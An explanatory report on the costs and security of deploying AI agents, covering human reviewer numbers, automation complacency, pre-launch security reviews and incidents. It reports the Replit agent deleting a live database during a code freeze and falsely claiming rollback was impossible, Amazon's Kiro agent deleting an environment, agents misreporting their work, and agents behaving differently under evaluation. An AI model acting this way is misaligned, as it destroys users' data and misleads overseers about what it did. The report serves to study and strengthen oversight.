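The Replit case shows in more detail how excess access turns a mistake into a loss. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* explains that the agent had direct access to the production database while it developed the app. At the time, Replit apps used one database for both testing and live data, which SaaStr had not realized.

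Lemkin reminded the agent of the code freeze repeatedly, including eleven times in capital letters, but Replit had no setting to enforce it. After some of its queries returned no results, the agent ran destructive commands on the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. It later wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence of what caused it. The reason for the commands remains unclear, but they succeeded because the agent had permission to run them.

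Accounts differ on how Lemkin got the data back after the agent falsely claimed that rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it manually, but Lemkin wrote in a post quoted in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* that "the rollback did work". According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and within days announced that the company would separate development and production databases automatically. He also promised better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. Replit's *Development and production* now states that the agent cannot modify the production database. The agent can read live data through a read-only copy, and its changes to the structure of the development database reach the live one only when the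 user publishes the app and approves them. SaaStr thought Replit's changes addressed most of its problems but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

The shared database was Replit's default, and many small customers probably never questioned it. A developer might well have asked which database the agent was using, but SaaStr was building the app without one. Still, the agent had not replaced anyone, and none of the accounts suggests that it had this access because of pressure to save on wages.

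Some users disliked the fix. In the Replit forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user called the separation "honestly a little annoying" for an app under active development. Another suggested connecting the live app to the development database, which would give the agent access to the live data again.

### Limits that leave the agent useful

Users annoyed by limits on an agent have a point, because an agent that can't act saves little work. Security chiefs seem to share this worry, judging by the title of Townsend's (2026) article, *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*. How much value a limit destroys depends on the limit and the job.

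With read-only access, the refund agent could find the order but not pay the customer. The restriction limits an agent much less if its job is to answer questions, write reports or look for faults, and Replit's agent can still inspect live data with read-only access. Read-only access doesn't protect confidentiality, since an attacker who takes over the agent may still be able to copy everything it reads.

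A spending cap suits the refund agent better. If nine in ten refunds are under $100, a $100 cap lets the agent handle those and sends the rest to a person. The shop also needs a daily limit, because an attacker could otherwise collect a thousand refunds of $99 each. With a limit of $5,000 a day, the shop can lose at most $5,000 a day until someone notices.

An agent can do all the same tasks with temporary credentials. Issuing and renewing them takes engineering work, but 20% of the organizations in Baron's survey already renewed agents' credentials continuously or for each use. daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* reports that Railway now offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens instead of long-lived ones stored on disk. An expired token is useless to a thief or to an agent that finds it in a file. Until the token expires, though, the agent can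 still make any mistake that the token's scope allows.

Making actions reversible, where possible, may be the cheapest limit on agents. Under Railway's new rule, an agent can delete a database as easily as before, and the main cost is storing the data for another 48 hours. But someone has to notice the problem in time, and some actions can't be reversed, such as leaking a customer list or, sometimes, sending a refund to a criminal's card.

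With these measures, a firm can restrict an agent considerably and still save most of the labor. Many firms already do roughly this. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments*, 53% of organizations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier ones, while only 13% reported full autonomy. The objection is strongest for the last few percent of a job, where the task requires a powerful permission and the action can't be undone. The Australian Signals Directorate advises limiting agents to low-risk tasks, which would leave that work to people the firm would have to keep paying.

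## How many people are kept to check the agents

A firm needs people to do the work it doesn't give to an agent and to check the work the agent does. The hypothetical firm that replaces a team of 100 keeps ten reviewers, who cost $0.9 million a year. Whether ten are enough depends on how many cases the agent handles, how long each check takes, and how often reviewers notice a mistake in a case they check.

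### What ten reviewers can check

Suppose the agent now handles all 10,000 cases a day that the team used to handle. If a check takes three minutes, one reviewer can check 140 cases in a seven-hour day, so reviewing every case takes 72 people. Ten reviewers can check 14% of the cases.

If 1% of cases contain a harmful error, the agent makes 100 harmful errors a day. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors they see will stop 80 a day if they review everything. Ten reviewers who pick cases at random will stop about 11, and about 89 will go through.

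Each reviewer costs $90,000, 50% more than a member of the old team. Full review would therefore cost nearly $6.5 million a year, more than the firm used to pay the whole team, and the agent costs another $1.2 million.

| Reviewers | Cases checked | Errors stopped per day | Net saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | $4.8 million |
| 10 | 14% | 11 | $3.9 million |
| 53 | 74% | 59 | About zero |
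| 72 | 100% | 80 | Loss of $1.7 million |

Full review costs so much because checking a case is not much quicker than handling it. Each member of the old team handled 100 cases a day, and a reviewer checks only 140. If a check took 30 seconds, 12 people could review everything for about $1.1 million.

With three-minute checks, one more reviewer stops about 1.1 more errors a day, or 280 over 250 working days, at a cost of roughly $320 per error. If the average error does $400 of harm and the firm bears 60% of it, as it did for the breach in the launch example, the firm loses $240 per error. That is less than the $320 it would spend to stop the error, so it has no financial reason to hire the reviewer, even though the total harm exceeds the cost of preventing it.

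### Checking before, after or on an alert

A firm can require approval before each action, sample the agent's work afterwards, or have software watch the agent and alert a person when something looks wrong.

Approval lets a person stop a mistake before it does harm, but the agent has to wait, possibly overnight. The table shows why few firms could afford approval for every action, though they can reserve it for the riskier ones. If the cases were refunds and a tenth of them exceeded $100, approving those would occupy just over seven of the ten reviewers. The remaining reviewers could check about 400 of the other 9,000 refunds, or 4%.

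Reviewers who sample afterwards find the same 11 errors a day but can only correct those that are still reversible. Sampling is better at revealing patterns. If a faulty update tripled the agent's error rate, reviewers would find about 34 errors a day instead of 11 and would probably notice the change. A single serious mistake or attack would have only an 11% chance of being caught. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, includes a report that Deloitte produced for an Australian government department for A$440,000. After publication, an academic outside the firm found that the report contained references fabricated by an AI tool.

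*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing only their outputs, and that no test before launch can cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. It concludes that people need to supervise agents while the agents work. Constant supervision would take even more labor than the 72 reviewers provide, so a firm would need software to decide when a person should check on an agent.

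Such monitoring can make ten reviewers far more effective. If a filter picked out 1,400 cases that contained 60 of the day's 100 errors, the reviewers would stop 48 of those 60, compared with 11 if the filter did no better than random sampling.

It's also hard to know what should trigger an alert. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to open a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. The agent later reported that a piece of setup was missing, despite having inspected the code that contained it. A supervisor who saw the first mistake could have taken over, checked the agent's later statements more closely, or let it carry on. Interrupting an agent after every failed attempt to open a file would use up much of the time it was supposed to save.

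The alert may also come too late. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* found that, as agents become more autonomous, people may regain control only once a consequential action has begun or finished. In some incidents, the agent acted faster than anyone could reasonably have responded. An alert therefore works best if it also pauses the agent. Woollacott reports in *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* that, to stop agents, 49% of organizations in one survey relied on disabling their identities or revoking their tokens, and 42% on shutting down the computing environment, though neither method reverses a payment the agent has already sent.

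### How often people notice an agent's mistakes

Reviewers may catch fewer than the assumed 80% of the errors they see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and contained an error that the checks did not detect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

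Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the error, they still rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but often it could not have exposed the error. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily have revealed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the error but did not recognize what it meant.

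If the ten reviewers caught errors at the same rate as these participants, they would stop between five and six a day, while reviewing every case would stop 39. Longer checks might help. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference may be because finding an error creates more work. But doubling each check to six minutes would halve the share of cases the reviewers could cover, to 7%.

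These were small planted errors in an exercise with little at stake, and experienced refund staff might do much better on refunds. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners 17%, though those groups had only seven and six people. On the other hand, two-thirds of the tasks contained an error, and a reviewer who finds an error in only one of every hundred cases has less reason to stay alert.

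Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. This is encouraging for firms that might test reviewers with planted errors and tell them what they missed, but practice could also explain some of the improvement.

A better display may help reviewers work faster without making them much more accurate. In three user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they read a long record of an agent's steps. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Faster checks would still help a firm with ten reviewers cover more cases. The extra confidence could be harmful if managers took it as a sign that the checks were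 working.

### Automation complacency and the Uber crash

People tend to watch a system less closely when it is usually right, which researchers call automation complacency. Dissanayake and colleagues found possible evidence of it within a single session. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

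A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, gives much fuller evidence of what complacency can do. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. One employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* summarizes the investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could no longer avoid one within the braking limits Uber had set. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if that would only soften an impact, and relied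 on the operator to brake in that case. The operator was looking down toward her phone. She looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

Uber also disabled the Volvo's factory emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two could interfere with each other. In simulations described in the full NTSB report, the factory system alone avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. With that system off, the operator was the last safeguard. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

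She had completed the same test route 73 times with the car driving itself. The board called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. This is a problem for a firm that expects a better agent to need less careful watching. If the agent in the example improved until only one case in a thousand contained an error, a reviewer checking 140 cases a day would see one about once a week. The agent would do far less harm overall, but the reviewer would be more likely to miss the errors that remained.

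Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and record unusual events. Uber merged the two jobs during September and October, less than six months before the crash. It told the board that this was an operational decision that let it add test vehicles, and that a new tablet had made recording events simple enough for one person.

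A press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, which quotes a former operator, links the change to Uber's aim of accumulating more testing miles. This fits Uber's account, because the same number of operators can run twice as many cars if each works alone. Some public agencies have removed human checks explicitly to save money, but none of these accounts says that Uber was trying to reduce its wage bill. Uber's Tempe site still had 254 operators for 40 cars when the crash happened, according to NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Uber reduced the labor needed for each car on the road, but the available evidence does not establish whether it also wanted to spend less on labor.

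The board disagreed with Uber's view that the tablet made up for the missing person. It accepted that the tablet simplified the work, but found that the remaining operator had more to do than before and sometimes had to look away from the road to use it. It also found that Uber had removed a layer of safety. A second person might have seen Herzberg or told the operator to put down her phone. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) notes that General Motors' Cruise used two safety drivers.

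Uber could have checked on its operators through the camera facing them in each car, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. The board found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash, and she had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber could not give investigators records of when it had carried out phone checks. Yet between April 2017 and February 2018, the few reviews it did identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy.

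The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in every car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed cameras that sounded an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds.

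Someone reviewing refunds has minutes rather than seconds to decide, and can take a second look. But a firm that cuts reviewers because its agent rarely fails is taking a similar risk, and it may also have nobody checking whether the remaining reviewers are paying attention.

### Why checking may stay expensive

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as agents get cheaper, firms will hand them more work than people can afford to check. Their model arranges tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, from the easiest to automate to the hardest, and gives each task i two costs:

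cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t(i) / S

K is the available computing power, adjusted for the knowledge that AI systems can draw on. In the second formula, w is the checker's wage, S is the checker's experience, and t(i) is how long a mistake in the task takes to come to light. A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than the human wage. It can afford to verify the result if that costs less than a budget B, which reflects how much the firm stands to lose from a mistake.

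If computing power doubles, the cost of automating every task halves. The cost of verification falls much more slowly, if at all, because people need years to build the experience it requires. More and more tasks therefore enter the paper's "runaway risk zone", where they are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

The time t(i) matters a good deal for security. If an agent fails to pay a refund, the firm finds out within days because the customer complains, but if the agent leaks the customer table, the firm may not find out for months. A firm may therefore be able to afford to verify only some of an agent's work.

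Experience can also decline. In the model, people gain it by doing the work or practicing on simulations, and lose a fixed fraction of it each year. If a firm halves the hands-on work and adds no simulated practice, experience eventually halves and the cost of verification doubles. The paper calls this the "missing junior loop", because junior employees no longer do the routine work that would have taught them to check it. The ten reviewers in the example probably come from the old team. When they leave, the firm may have nobody who has handled a case.

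Experienced reviewers can also become too expensive. A reviewer who costs $90,000 has to check at least 50% more cases than one who costs $60,000, or catch more errors, to be worth the difference. Catalini and colleagues point out that expertise makes verification more expensive if experts' pay rises faster than their efficiency.

The harm from unverified work in the model is

(1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

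where L is the amount of work agents do, s is the share of it that people can verify, and τ is how closely the agents' work matches what people want. The hypothetical firm's figures fit this loosely. With 10,000 cases, 14% verified and 99% correct, the formula gives 86 bad cases a day. The earlier figure was 89 because the reviewers also miss some of the errors they see. Part of the harm falls on customers and others outside the firm, which makes unverified output what economists call an externality.

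These results follow from assumptions that Catalini and colleagues do not test with data. They take wages, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given. They also assume that checking work builds no experience, although someone who reviews 140 cases a day presumably learns from them. If reviewing teaches people enough, the decline in experience could be much smaller than the model predicts.

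There is some evidence that junior jobs are being lost. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, concentrated where firms used AI mainly to automate work rather than to assist people. This supports the claim that fewer people are getting the training reviewers need, but it doesn't show that firms will lack competent reviewers in ten years.

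### Whether AI can check AI

Firms could use a second AI system to check the first. It could read all 10,000 cases, including those the agent handles overnight, and its cost would fall along with the cost of computing. Catalini and colleagues accept that this would be cheap, but object that two similar systems are likely to miss the same things, so the checker may approve exactly the mistakes the agent tends to make. They represent this as a penalty that multiplies the rate at which agents drift away from what people want. They assume the penalty is much greater than one, but don't estimate it. If it were close to one, their case against AI checkers would mostly disappear.

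*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) offers some evidence that AI systems can catch each other's errors. In three experiments, a human worked with a lead agent and several sub-agents, and the researchers recorded who introduced and who caught each error. The human caught 12% of the sub-agents' errors in two experiments and 26% in the third. Between 40% and 55% of all corrections involved more than one AI agent. The agents tended to diagnose problems from code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense.

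These figures are encouraging for AI checkers, but they can't settle whether blind spots are shared, because they include only errors that someone caught.

An AI checker would be worth having even if it shared serious blind spots with the agent. Suppose it flags cases for the ten reviewers, but half of the agent's 100 daily errors are of a kind it can't recognize. If it flags 40 of the other 50 and the reviewers stop 32 of those, they stop almost three times as many errors as they would with a random sample.

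But reviewers who looked only at flagged cases would never see the 50 errors the AI checker can't recognize. The firm might see fewer flagged errors and conclude that the agent was improving. If two of the ten reviewers kept checking cases at random, they would find about one of these errors a day, which should be enough to reveal the problem within a week or two. So an AI checker can reduce the number of people needed, but it is a poor reason to end random human checks.

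Attacks are harder to catch, because an attacker can look for text that gets past both the agent and its checker. A firm can make this more difficult by using a different model as the checker and having it examine the payment record instead of the customer's message. Some mistakes can be caught without AI. For example, a payment system can reject any refund larger than the original charge, and no message can override that rule.

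Asking an agent to check its own work is the weakest way to use agents as checkers. Some participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues did this, including one who copied the instructions to the agent and told it to handle the unusual cases. Dissanayake and colleagues warn that this can look like verification but involve no independent judgment about what might be wrong.

### How many firms still require human approval

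Many firms have already reduced human approval. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said that AI in their organizations now acted alone on matters that a person would have had to approve a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system with nobody checking its work.

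Zorz's 70% figure would include organizations that dropped approval for one minor task as well as those that dropped it for everything, so it shows the direction of change better than its extent. Darktrace, which sells AI-based security software, asked a narrower question and got a very different result. Only 14% of the security professionals it surveyed let AI take corrective action on its own in their security operations, while 70% required human approval. Zorz's figure also doesn't show why firms dropped approval. Some may have wanted to save labor, and others may have had good evidence that the agent was reliable.

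The answers about records are more worrying. In the October survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* reported in 2025 that 52% of companies could track and audit all the data their agents used or shared. The questions differ too much to show whether firms have got better or worse at auditing their agents.

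At about half of the organizations in the October survey, hiring more reviewers would not be enough to get all of the agents' work checked, because some of it is not recorded.

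## What is left out of the security review before launch

A firm that keeps few people to check an agent's work after launch depends more on the security review to find the agent's weaknesses beforehand. In the hypothetical launch, the review takes three months and costs the firm $975,000 in forgone savings, so managers have a strong reason to shorten it.

The joint guidance on agents is a suitable standard for judging what firms leave out of the review. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released it on May 1 with the Australian Signals Directorate and the other agencies. Its recommendations cover the whole life of an agent, from design to daily operation. A firm can make the nine checks below before launch. The guidance gives no time estimates, so the durations are illustrative. They add up to the hypothetical firm's three months, or 65 working days, and the work costs $100,000 at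 $1,000 per person per day.

| Check | Working days to complete | Person-days of work |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 5 | 5 |
| Likely attacks | 5 | 10 |
| Access check | 10 | 10 |
| Hostile-input tests | 15 | 30 |
| Supplier check | 15 | 5 |
| Logging | 5 | 15 |
| Rollback | 5 | 12 |
| Incident plan | 4 | 11 |
| Named owner | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 65 | 100 |

### Finding out how the agent could fail

The team first lists everything the agent consists of and connects to, including its model, tools, data sources and keys. The agencies want firms to keep a registry of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key that is not on it. The inventory takes a week because engineers in several departments set up the connections. A rushed team copies the list from the project plan and misses anything the engineers added later, such as a test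 account, so nobody checks that account or remembers to close it.

Next, the team works out who might attack the agent and how, which security engineers call threat modeling. Published catalogs of attacks help, though the agencies warn that they may miss some attacks unique to agents. A rushed team can save the week this takes by reusing the analysis it wrote for the company's old chatbot. The chatbot could not pay anyone, so that analysis omits refunds to a criminal's card, and nobody builds a defense against them.

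The access check compares the permissions the agent holds with those its tasks require. Under time pressure, a team may only confirm that the agent can reach every system it needs, and an agent with full administrator access would pass that test. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a firm gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and evaluates the permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. Then an attacker compromises a low-risk tool the agent uses, and starts changing contracts and approving payments. The logs look legitimate because the actions run under the agent's own identity. A firm therefore has to repeat the access check when other systems start to depend on the agent.

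Hostile-input tests take the most work. Testers attack a copy of the agent in an isolated environment with invented customers and fake money. Each time an attack works, engineers have to change something and the testers try again. A rushed team might try 20 attacks it found online and record a pass. If the agent obeys one hostile message in 200, it has a 90% chance of resisting all 20. The team would need about 600 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, and an attacker can send that many messages for almost nothing.

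Even after thorough testing, a good result is a weak reason to give an agent more access. The agencies note that agents may behave differently during an evaluation and that small changes in meaning can alter the result.

### Suppliers, records and recovery

The supplier check takes little work but a lot of waiting. The firm asks each supplier what its component contains, who can update it and what access it needs. The agencies recommend using a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and allowing only approved versions of each tool. They describe attackers who publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate tools, and tools that load new code while they run. A rushed team accepts the supplier's assurances and connects the component. The firm may then have a weakness it can't see and only the supplier can fix.

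To review logging, engineers decide what to record and then try to reconstruct a test refund from the records alone. A rushed team keeps whatever each system records by default, so the records show the payment but not the reason for it, as with the kettle refund. Recording everything doesn't fully solve the problem. The agencies warn that agents' logs can be so long and repetitive that useful information is hard to extract.

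Rollback means returning the agent and its data to their state before a failure. The Digital Transformation Agency's standard for Australian government bodies calls for both rollback and kill switches, so that staff can quickly halt an agent and restore the last safe state. A team can know that rollback works only by trying it on a copy of the system. A rushed team just confirms that backups exist, and may learn in an emergency that they are incomplete or that the agent was able to delete them.

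The incident plan sets out who switches the agent off, who cancels its keys and who informs customers. The agencies tell firms to write and test such plans. A rushed team reuses the company's general plan, which may not cover who handles refunds while the agent is off. This gap is more serious if the agent has replaced the refund team, because switching it off then stops all refunds. A manager who suspects an attack may therefore wait for proof before switching it off.

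In the last of the nine checks, one person accepts responsibility for the agent's risks and gets the authority to stop it. This check is the cheapest, and a team can skip it without noticing by leaving the project manager in charge. When the project ends, the manager moves on, and nobody is responsible for fixing what the review left unfinished.

### Shortening the review without skipping checks

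The hypothetical firm could shorten the review from 65 working days to 35 without dropping any step. The inventory, the analysis of likely attacks, the access check and the hostile-input tests build on one another and take 35 days in sequence. The other five checks take 30 days, and other staff can start them as soon as the inventory is complete.

The delay now costs about $525,000, or $625,000 including the review work. The firm expects the review to save $720,000, so it no longer has a financial reason to skip the review. The margin is only $95,000, or about six more working days of delay. Fixing a serious problem could easily take that long, although a review that finds one is also worth more than the firm expected.

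The faster review needs about three full-time people, compared with one or two for the slower one. A firm with a small security team may have to do the checks one after another, which in this example would make the review cost more than it saves.

### Who can stop a launch

Several people can delay a launch or skip the review, and their reasons differ. Predictions of how they will behave are mostly inferred from what firms usually reward.

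The executive who promised the savings can usually postpone the launch but loses money by doing so. If the executive's bonus is 1% of the first year's net saving, a three-month delay costs them a certain $9,750, while the review lowers the chance of a breach that year from 6% to 2%. An executive who expects to change jobs after a year is better off waiting only if a breach would cost them personally more than about $244,000. Many executives would still wait, out of professional pride or concern for customers, even though the bonus doesn't reward it.

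The product team that builds the agent knows best which shortcuts it took, and it can delay the launch by reporting that the agent isn't ready. But if managers judge the team on launch dates and usage, reporting a shortcut creates more work and makes the team look late.

The security team has the opposite bias. It gets blamed for a breach but gets no credit for wages saved, so it may demand checks that cost more than they are worth to anyone. A firm shouldn't simply defer to the team, and the survey for Cequence suggests that few do. Okta found that 31% of security chiefs, and only 12% of those in the United States, felt fully aligned with their executives and board on how much AI risk was acceptable. These figures indicate how common disagreement is but don't establish who was right.

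Employees can bypass the security review entirely by using AI without asking. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* reports a March survey of 292 executives and 492 office workers, all of whom worked with AI. Of the workers, 52% had used AI tools without approval, while 90% of the executives were confident they could see which AI tools their organization used. The reasons workers gave for skipping approval included the ease of using their own accounts (80%) and a slow or difficult approval process (57%). Only 6% said they did not know they needed approval.

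These answers cover chatbots and writing assistants as well as agents, so they don't show how many employees deploy agents on their own. They do suggest that long reviews will lead some people to stop submitting their tools for review, an effect the hypothetical example leaves out. The share of workers who had used unapproved AI also varied widely between countries, with 67% in the United States and 31% in France.

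### How many agents launch with full approval

One often repeated figure, 14.4%, comes from *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a report by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. Shadow AI Watch presents it as the share of agents that went live with full security and IT approval. According to MCPProxy's *85.6% of Your Deployed Agents Don't Have Full IT Approval* (2026), it is the share of organizations that had full approval for all their agents, although the article's title suggests the first reading.

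The result depends heavily on whether the figure counts firms or agents. In a hypothetical group of 100 firms with 50 agents each, if 86 firms each had one agent without full approval, fewer than 2% of the 5,000 agents would lack it. If the figure refers to agents, about 4,280 would. MCPProxy discusses this distinction explicitly, so its reading is more credible. On that reading, most organizations had at least one agent running without full approval, and the total number of such agents is unknown.

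The survey covered 919 executives and practitioners, according to Claw Times. Gravitee's report also used a separate poll of 750 technology executives, which the research firm Opinion Matters conducted in December 2025. In a press release carried by CIO Dive (2026), Gravitee says that 88% of firms had experienced or suspected a security or privacy incident involving an agent in the past year. This figure combines confirmed and suspected incidents, and it doesn't show whether the agents involved had approval.

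A survey of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers provides more direct evidence of pressure to approve AI. The security company TrendAI commissioned it from Sapio Research, according to Trend Micro's *Securing the AI-Powered Enterprise* (2026). Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) reports that 67% of respondents had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven called the concerns "extreme" but said that competition and internal demand had overridden them. It is unclear from the wording whether this means one in seven of all respondents (14%) or of those who felt pressured (about 10% of all respondents).

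The 67% who felt pressure did not necessarily approve something unsafe. The question also covered AI in general rather than agents specifically. Trend Micro attributes the pressure to competitors and internal demand. That demand might include pressure to save on wages, but the published results don't report this separately.

### Amazon's Kiro outage in December 2025

In mid-December 2025, a customer-facing service run by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to the system. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

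Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. Changes like this normally required a second person's approval, but the engineers involved did not need it, so Kiro could make changes without it. A senior AWS employee said there had been at least two such outages, which were "small but entirely foreseeable".

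Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

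In both accounts the access was too broad, which is the most important point for a security review. A proper access check could have found the misconfigured role whether or not an AI tool was going to use it. The accounts differ on how much Kiro's involvement mattered. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but a person might have been less likely to choose to, and Amazon's statement gives no error rates for people or for Kiro.

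Afterwards, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production systems. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that this is hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. The objection is weak, since peer review is also a sensible response to user error. But the new review requirement does show that Amazon considered the missing approval worth fixing.

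Amazon also disputes accounts of the other outage. It first said the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Employees also said that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking adoption. Such a target encourages developers to use the tool whether or not its permissions are right. But nobody has reported that the engineer used Kiro to meet the target, and the outage involved an agent that was assisting engineers, not one that had replaced them.

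### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a single week in March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). During one, which lasted about six hours, customers could not check out, see prices or open their account information. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 users had problems during an outage that month. Amazon attributed the outage to a "software code deployment".

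The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" in recent months. The note listed new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established" among the contributing factors. Roytburg writes that someone deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" before the meeting, and that the newspaper had seen both versions. Whoever deleted it could have been trying to hide the cause or correcting a mistake.

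Amazon said that the incidents were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems should not have let the error spread as far as it did.

Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats the outages as a lesson in governing agents, but according to Amazon, a person made the change, so limiting the AI tool's permissions would not have prevented it. An inventory of the tool's data sources might have, if someone had noticed that the wiki was out of date.

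Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of its retail business, according to documents that CNBC obtained and Roytburg describes. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that this 90-day "code safety reset" covered about 335 systems. NDTV reports that engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it.

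Amazon denies having introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The denial is compatible with the reset if the two reviews apply to every change to those systems, with or without AI. It is harder to reconcile with the briefing note, in which Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. He may have announced a rule that never took effect, but this is unclear from the published accounts.

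Amazon had laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and 16,000 more in January 2026. The timing of the layoffs does not show that they caused any of the outages. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units had to handle more urgent incidents each day because of the job cuts, which is firsthand evidence of a heavier workload. Amazon disputes that the cuts increased outages.

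Finding out who is right would require comparing incident rates before and after the layoffs, on teams that lost staff and on similar teams that did not. The rates would have to be per code change, because AI tools let engineers make more changes. Neither Amazon's statements nor the press reports give those figures.

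## How unfixed weaknesses accumulate and become harder to repair

A firm that launches an agent without a full security review can still repair the agent's weaknesses later. Whether it keeps up depends on how quickly it adds new ones:

next quarter's weaknesses = this quarter's weaknesses + weaknesses added − weaknesses repaired

Suppose a firm launches 20 agents a quarter, each with three weaknesses, such as a key that opens too many systems, a log that omits the reasons for payments, and no tested rollback. The firm adds 60 weaknesses a quarter and repairs 30. If it started with none, after eight quarters it has 160 agents and 240 unrepaired weaknesses.

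If experienced staff leave at the start, each repair might take 50% longer. Even if the firm replaces all their hours, it would then make only 20 repairs a quarter, and the number of unfixed weaknesses would reach 320.

| | Experienced staff stay | Experienced staff leave |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses added per quarter | 60 | 60 |
| Weaknesses repaired per quarter | 30 | 20 |
| Stock after eight quarters | 240 | 320 |
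| Further quarters to clear it if launches stop | 8 | 16 |

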